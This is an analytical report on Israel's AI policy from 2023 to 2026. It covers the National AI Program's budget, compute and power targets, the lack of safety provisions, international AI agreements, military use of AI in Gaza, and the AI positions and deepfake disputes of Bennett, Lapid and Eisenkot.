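The gap in annual spending is smaller than the word "modest" suggests, because Nagel's NIS 25 billion over five years is NIS 5 billion a year and the Directorate had NIS 3 billion for 2026. The gap in state-owned processors is far larger. Globes put the price of Nvidia's newest processors at $135,000 each, so 100,000 would cost $13.5 billion, about twice the $6.7 billion at which The Jerusalem Post valued Nagel's whole plan. The government can therefore reach its target only if private companies buy most of the processors, which officials were counting on.

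This is close to what INSS had recommended, though Globes treated it as a retreat. INSS said Israel should care about the total compute in the country and let companies own most of it. Other complaints are harder to answer. Without an itemized budget, nobody can tell which measures the government will pay for. The quantum tender overlaps with a plan that another state body, the Israel Innovation Authority, was already carrying out. The June resolution had promised "sovereign" infrastructure, but the government planned to build its supercomputer abroad because construction would be faster there. A foreign government could then cut off Israel's access to it.

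Electricity was the most urgent problem. Israel's electricity regulator had stopped approving grid connections for new data centers for four months. The Directorate replied that it was working with the regulator and the Finance Ministry on new approval criteria, and was confident that Israel could supply two gigawatts, enough for most of the demand. That is twenty times the power of the data center Musk used as an example at Fremont. A senior industry source told Globes that the Directorate had started small because its task was so large, but called the result "too little and too late".

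After Netanyahu lost his majority, Askal kept the targets. At a conference on 9 November he again promised two gigawatts, 100,000 processors, a quantum computer and an Israeli foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others can build. The Directorate opened its institute the same day. According to the Hebrew site of Israel National News, the institute is to take on 10 to 14 projects a year, such as improving fourth-grade mathematics results and reducing traffic on Route 6, and bring five of the first ten into use within a year. The site's report gives no budget for the targets, and the next government may change them.

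### Who controls the switch

Askal also argues for the program from a fear of losing control, though his fear differs from Netanyahu's. He told the conference that national infrastructure will soon run on AI, and that whoever controls it will control "the switch of states" (as translated in i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief*, 2026). Halperin (2026) reported in *בעוד חמש שנים, רוב המדינות יאבדו את הריבונות שלהן לענקיות ה-AI* that Askal had predicted in October that most countries would lose their sovereignty to the AI giants within five years. The government wants an Israeli model so that electricity, water and hospitals will not depend on foreign companies, according to Walla's *מדינה שלא שולטת ב-AI שלה לא שולטת בעצמה* (2026).

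The worry is reasonable, because a foreign company or its government could cut off a service that hospitals rely on, and a country with its own model would have something to fall back on. But Askal was asking who would control AI, whereas Netanyahu had warned in 2023 that nobody might control it. An Israeli model does not help with that, because if the system that runs a water network misbehaves, the damage is the same whoever owns it. Such a failure can also do more damage as a country hands more of its infrastructure over to AI.

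### Safety, regulation and jobs

The government's summary of the June resolution, which Israel National News and Ynet's *Government Approves National Artificial Intelligence Plan* published, contains no provision on testing AI systems for safety or keeping control of them. INSS, CTech and Globes do not mention either subject in their accounts of the Nagel report. A summary is very unlikely to omit a major aim, though it could omit a small clause. Askal came closest to a safety policy in November, when he called for AI systems that people can trust, clear responsibility for what those systems do, and protection against hacking. He did not announce any required tests or a body to carry them out.

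The government could answer that Israel has little to test because it does not build the most powerful models. According to The Jerusalem Post, Askal said in June that the great powers were in an "arms race" over research, energy and models, while Israel's advantage lay in applying AI to practical problems. This is a fair description of Israel's position, and it means that Israeli rules alone could do little to prevent a takeover by a superintelligence built elsewhere. But it is hard to reconcile with Netanyahu's claim at the United Nations that Israel was among the few nations leading the development of AI, or with his ambition to make it an AI superpower. Even a country that only applies AI needs to know whether the foreign models in its hospitals and power stations are safe. The argument also no longer holds if Israel trains a large model of its own.

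The government made less progress on regulation than on infrastructure. In 2025 the privacy authority, the cyber directorate and the Justice Ministry were drafting different and sometimes contradictory rules, according to Globes. CTech's *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI* reported that Netanyahu's office had moved to take over a planned center of expertise on AI regulation from the Ministry of Innovation. The Directorate says it wants enough regulation to create order without stifling innovation, and Askal has called for "flexible" rules. Officials did more detailed work on banking and insurance, where an inter-ministerial team on AI in finance made recommendations on explaining automated decisions, keeping people involved, preventing discrimination and managing risk. These safeguards are useful to someone whose bank has refused a loan, but they have little to do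 with the dangers that Netanyahu ranked highest.

Job losses are the one danger from his 2023 list that the program addresses directly. The resolution creates a national mechanism to draw up a long-term policy on changes in the labor market. The number of people affected may be very large, since The Jerusalem Post's headline referred to four million people preparing to change jobs, which is close to Israel's whole workforce. Nearly three years before the resolution, Netanyahu conceded in Fremont that governments might have to support people without work, but the published summary mentions no benefit, no tax to pay for one and no deadline for the policy.

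### International commitments

Israel joined two international agreements on AI after Netanyahu called for countries to act together. One was the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023, which came out of the British summit that Dowden had announced at the United Nations. The 28 countries that agreed to it, along with the European Union, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through either deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. It is the clearest statement on loss of control that the Israeli government has agreed to, though it created no binding duties. Netanyahu had proposed in Fremont that like-minded states settle the rules first, but Israel joined this declaration alongside China.

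The other was the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Israel signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, as did the United States, Britain and the European Union. Those signatories look much more like the group Netanyahu had in mind. Unlike the declaration, the convention is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. But it excludes national defense and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it does nothing about wars driven by AI. Two months after the signing, the State Comptroller urged ministers to bring Israel's own AI principles into line with "the signed international treaty" and approve them.

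The June 2026 resolution calls for more international alliances, with the stated purpose of making Israel a hub for developing and selling AI. Israel National News' text of that provision doesn't mention agreeing on rules, which was the purpose of Netanyahu's 2023 plan.

### AI in the war in Gaza

Within months of Netanyahu's warning about AI-driven wars, journalists reported that Israel's army used AI to help select targets in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, wrote that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

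The critics' charge of hypocrisy is only partly right, because Netanyahu had warned that AI might start wars, and AI did not start this one. But if the officers' account is accurate, the army had run into the problem Balakrishnan described to the General Assembly, that machines leave people too little time to decide.

The army plans to use more AI. Its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said in November 2026 that commanders who cannot exploit the technology will fail in their missions (Ben Kimon, 2026, *הרמטכ"ל על הטמעת ה-AI בצבא*). A month later he said he was creating new branches for AI, robotics and space, and warned that AI was helping Israel's enemies close gaps that had taken decades to open (The Jerusalem Post, *Zamir warns AI is eroding Israel's technological edge*).

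## What Bennett, Lapid and Eisenkot have said about AI

Bennett has said much more about AI than Lapid or Eisenkot. Before entering politics, he co-founded the software company Cyota in 1999 and sold it for $145 million in 2005, according to CTech's *Naftali Bennett*. He spoke about AI several times in the spring of 2023, and by 2026 AI was part of his campaign to become prime minister again.

### Bennett's warnings in 2023

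Four months before Netanyahu went to Fremont, Bennett wrote a long Twitter post on AI, which CTech reported in *Israel must position itself as one of the three leading AI powers* on 8 May 2023. He wanted Israel to be one of the top three countries in AI by 2030, and expected the United States and China to take the first two places. He wrote that anyone who missed the revolution would be as irrelevant as the driver of a horse-drawn carriage in the era of cars. Netanyahu announced much the same goal for Israel that September.

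In the same post, Bennett called AI agents that form emotional bonds with people "extremely dangerous", because someone could use them to manipulate people en masse and individually at the same time. He imagined a bot that contacts a 17-year-old girl, learns her feelings and preferences, and then influences her politics or her shopping. Propagandists used to have to choose between one message for everybody and a human agent for each target, but with a chatbot they no longer do. Bennett offered no remedy beyond "We have to consider it", but his account is more useful than Netanyahu's, which included the manipulation of minds in a list at the United Nations without explaining it.

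In an interview with Fox News, apparently from the same spring, Bennett said AI could be "very dangerous if misused" and called for ethical, legal and social structures to keep it beneficial. He did not propose a particular law. He was more optimistic about jobs than Netanyahu, and said AI would displace many but also create many, as earlier revolutions had. Netanyahu doubted this in Fremont. Bennett thought people should use AI to augment their work. In medicine, he said, it could bring a doctor to "the 90% line", and someone with experience would do the rest. He did not explain why AI would stop at that line, and doctors would be protected only if it did.

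On 19 May 2023 Israel National News posted Bennett's talk on AI and its risks at the Asian Leadership Conference in South Korea, under the title *What would happen if AI got a 5000 IQ?* (2023). No human has an IQ near 5,000, so the title refers to superintelligence. In an English-language video from about the same time, possibly of the same talk, Bennett said that AI resembles nuclear technology, an amazing invention that could also destroy humanity. He wanted the world to create an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI immediately.

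This warning was graver than Netanyahu's at the United Nations, which did not mention extinction, and it came with a proposal for an institution. It did not specify how AI would destroy humanity. The nuclear comparison suggests misuse, while the question about a 5,000 IQ suggests loss of control.

The IAEA is also an awkward model for an Israeli leader. Its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them, and do little to restrain countries that already have them. Israel belongs to the agency but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it does not admit inspectors to its reactor at Dimona. An Israeli leader who proposes a similar agency for AI has to say whether Israel would let it inspect Israeli data centers.

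### Fake videos and poisoned data

Bennett returned to the subject on 17 November 2025 in an interview at an AI conference held by the newspaper Calcalist. CTech's *Bennett* reproduces the interview. With an election due within a year, he called deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, "very dangerous" because they can make a politician appear to say things they never said. He argued that democracy collapses if voters can't tell truth from lies. He wanted the Central Elections Committee to warn the parties in advance, monitor the campaign in real time and immediately declare any such video a fake.

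This was his most specific proposal for regulating AI. It could work against a video that millions of people see, but it would not help the 17-year-old in his earlier example, whose conversation with the bot is private.

In the same interview he said that "AI won't defeat humans", but that people who know how to use it will outperform those who do not. He was explaining why schools should let children use ChatGPT for homework, so the remark is about skills and is weak evidence of his views on superintelligence. Out of context, it sounds like a rejection of his 2023 warning.

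At the Cyber Week conference in Tel Aviv on 9 December 2025, Bennett said hackers could now expand their operations almost without limit by sending huge numbers of AI agents "behind enemy lines", according to The Media Line's *Former Israeli PM Bennett Calls for ‘Data Dome’*. He said such attacks could paralyse a hospital or erase people's savings, and that synthetic data and rapidly generated code made the agents nearly impossible to trace. If the agents are that hard to trace, this is a serious problem for Netanyahu's hope that fear of retaliation will restrain the great powers.

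Bennett proposed a national defense called a "Data Dome", which Israel would eventually share with its allies. The name comes from Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets. The comparison makes the idea look better than it is, because radar can detect an incoming rocket, whereas some of the attacks he described give no such warning. One was poisoning, in which an attacker feeds false data to an AI model or to the sensors it relies on. Bennett called this "basically corrupting the brain". A poisoned model may appear to work normally until a critical moment. He also said that in some cases 80 to 90 per cent of online discourse was fake, but The Media Line's report gives no source for the figure.

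In these two appearances, he warned only about misuse. This includes model poisoning, since a poisoned model acts against its owner's wishes only because a person has tampered with it.

### Making Israel indispensable

Bennett's office announced an advisory committee on AI on 17 June 2026, the day after Netanyahu's cabinet approved the National AI Program. Its members include Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford; Daniel Schreiber, who runs the insurance company Lemonade; and Meir Feder, who heads Tel Aviv University's center for AI and data science. The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett forms AI committee to shape Israel's tech policy* reported that the committee would recommend long-term policy on innovation, education, regulation and security, and study the opportunities and challenges that AI creates. Its stated aim was to make Israel a regional and global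 leader. Its work on regulation and challenges could include safety, but the announcement as reported did not mention safety specifically.

In a radio interview on 2 July, he explained why leadership mattered. He said that Israelis "are not popular in the world" and that repairing the country's reputation will take time. Until then, he argued, Israel should make sure that its friends need its technology. He said AI matters most because it is more like electricity than a computer, in that other things run on it, and a country without it is at the mercy of those that have it. He therefore said the government must "have an answer" at every layer, from energy and chips to models and applications, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Naftali Bennett*.

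The weak point is the models. Bennett conceded that Israel had probably missed its chance to build frontier models from scratch, which he said now costs "billions and billions". In November he had said trillions, which is far too high for training a model. He wanted to fill the gap with domestic development and lasting partnerships. But relying on a partner for the most important layer would make Israel dependent, which is safe only if the partner would lose as much as Israel by ending the partnership. Israel would have to sell the Americans something they could not easily buy elsewhere, perhaps from its cyber and defense industries, both of which Bennett mentioned. Using downloaded models would also reduce the dependence, because nobody can take them back.

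In the same interview, he made a promise that is hard to reconcile with his 2023 warning. He said every Israeli child would get a personal AI tutor: "The AI will teach. The teacher will educate." He had told Calcalist that such a tutor knows each child's situation and difficulties. A system that has this information and talks to a child every day could also do what he feared from the bot that befriends a teenager. Whether it does depends on who trains the tutor and who checks it. That is a question for regulators, and it is more pressing if the underlying model comes from abroad.

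On 19 August, at his party's conference on security and foreign policy, Bennett said that AI capabilities would soon be "even more important than nuclear weapons". He called AI "the next arms race of superpowers" and promised not to let Israel fall behind, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Naftali Bennett outlines four security concepts Israel must break*. In 2023 he had used the nuclear comparison to argue for an international agency, but this time he used it to argue for catching up. Like Netanyahu at the launch of the National AI Program ten days earlier, he named falling behind as the danger.

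Bennett gave the speech at a party conference ten weeks before an election, so it is poor evidence that he had stopped worrying about the destruction of humanity. It does show which argument he thought would win votes. It is also hard to reconcile with what he had said in July, because a country that cannot build frontier models is not really a contestant in a superpower race, though it can supply the contestants or buy from them.

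Bennett blamed the government for a "lag in the last four years". Four years is a slight overstatement, since Netanyahu had been back in office for less than three years and eight months, but the complaint is mostly fair given the delays the State Comptroller found. Bennett's quarrel with Netanyahu on AI is about speed and competence. Both want Israel in the top three, and Netanyahu's own AI chief, Askal, shares Bennett's fear of depending on foreign companies.

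### Lapid

Lapid's one recorded remark about AI is a joke insulting the government. In May 2023, as leader of the opposition, he attacked a clause he considered racist, which would have given priority to "the values of Zionism". He told the coalition that it would do no harm if AI replaced the entire government, according to Israel365 News' *Can AI rule Israel?* (2023). Tegmark later raised a similar possibility with Netanyahu, but seriously.

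Lapid has no known speech or article in English on losing control of AI, its misuse, its effect on jobs or its regulation. He may well have addressed these topics in Hebrew, so his views on them are unknown.

Bennett's claim in the Fox News interview that he had developed an AI strategy in office has some support. On 18 July 2022, less than three weeks after he handed over to Lapid, the innovation minister, Orit Farkash HaCohen, presented a national AI program of about NIS 2 billion for higher education, industry and government services, Hayadan reported. Officials must have prepared much of it while Bennett was prime minister.

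On 30 October 2022, two days before the election that Lapid lost, the government published a draft paper on AI policy, regulation and ethics for comment. The Tachlith Institute, an Israeli policy institute, praised it as comprehensive in a response written with a research center at the Hebrew University. When Netanyahu, in Fremont, promised a national AI policy, a draft of the part on regulation had existed for almost a year. The final version came out in December 2023. Government ministries write such papers, so the draft does not show what Lapid himself thought.

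### Eisenkot

Eisenkot's clearest connection with AI is as the target of a video from the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich. In the video, a Palestinian flag replaces an Israeli one and a caption says that an Eisenkot government would mean a Palestinian state. Around late June 2026, Eisenkot's party, Yashar, complained about the video to the elections committee. According to The Jerusalem Post, the party asked the committee's chairman to "set a clear boundary" and said that "fake AI content" must not replace facts in a campaign.

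In July, three years after Netanyahu told the United Nations that AI endangered democracy, he and his party, Likud, published an AI-generated video of their own. It shows Eisenkot running with open arms towards a young man whose shirt reads "Israeli unity", then swerving to embrace Mansour Abbas, the leader of the Arab party Ra'am. Many viewers thought the young man looked like Eisenkot's son, who was killed in the war in Gaza. i24NEWS's *Netanyahu accused of mocking Eisenkot's slain son in AI-generated campaign ad* reported that Likud replaced the young man with a woman after the outcry.

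Yashar's petition concerns misuse and, narrowly, regulation. It went to the same committee that Bennett had wanted to police deepfakes, but it raises a harder problem than the one he described. An official can declare that a politician never spoke the words in a fake recording. The claim that an Eisenkot government would create a Palestinian state, however, is a prediction, and Smotrich could have made it on a printed poster instead. A rule against deception would not clearly cover such a prediction, and a rule broad enough to do so would restrict ordinary political argument.

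The petition is also a party's complaint about its opponents in an election, and is little evidence of Eisenkot's view of AI. Azulay reported in *Eisenkot launches election campaign* (2026) that his main pledges at the launch on 30 June were to enlarge the army, set up a state commission of inquiry into the war and form a unifying government. His economic policy was vague enough that an analyst told The Jerusalem Post in August, "I couldn't tell you" what it was. No statement by Eisenkot on loss of control, on AI and jobs, or on the National AI Program has been found. The lack of statements doesn't indicate his view, particularly because the war so dominated the campaign.

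*Eisenkot seals 'Change Bloc' coalition pacts as emerging cabinet lineup takes shape* (i24NEWS, 1 December 2026) names no minister for AI or science. The National AI Directorate is part of the Prime Minister's Office, so Eisenkot would be responsible for it as prime minister unless he moved it. Bennett was to become finance minister, which would give him a large say over whether the program gets the itemized budget it lacks. Lapid was to become foreign minister, and his ministry would normally take part in negotiating any international agreement on AI.

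They may not have long to use these powers. Eisenkot has promised new elections if he cannot broaden his coalition, according to The Jerusalem Post.
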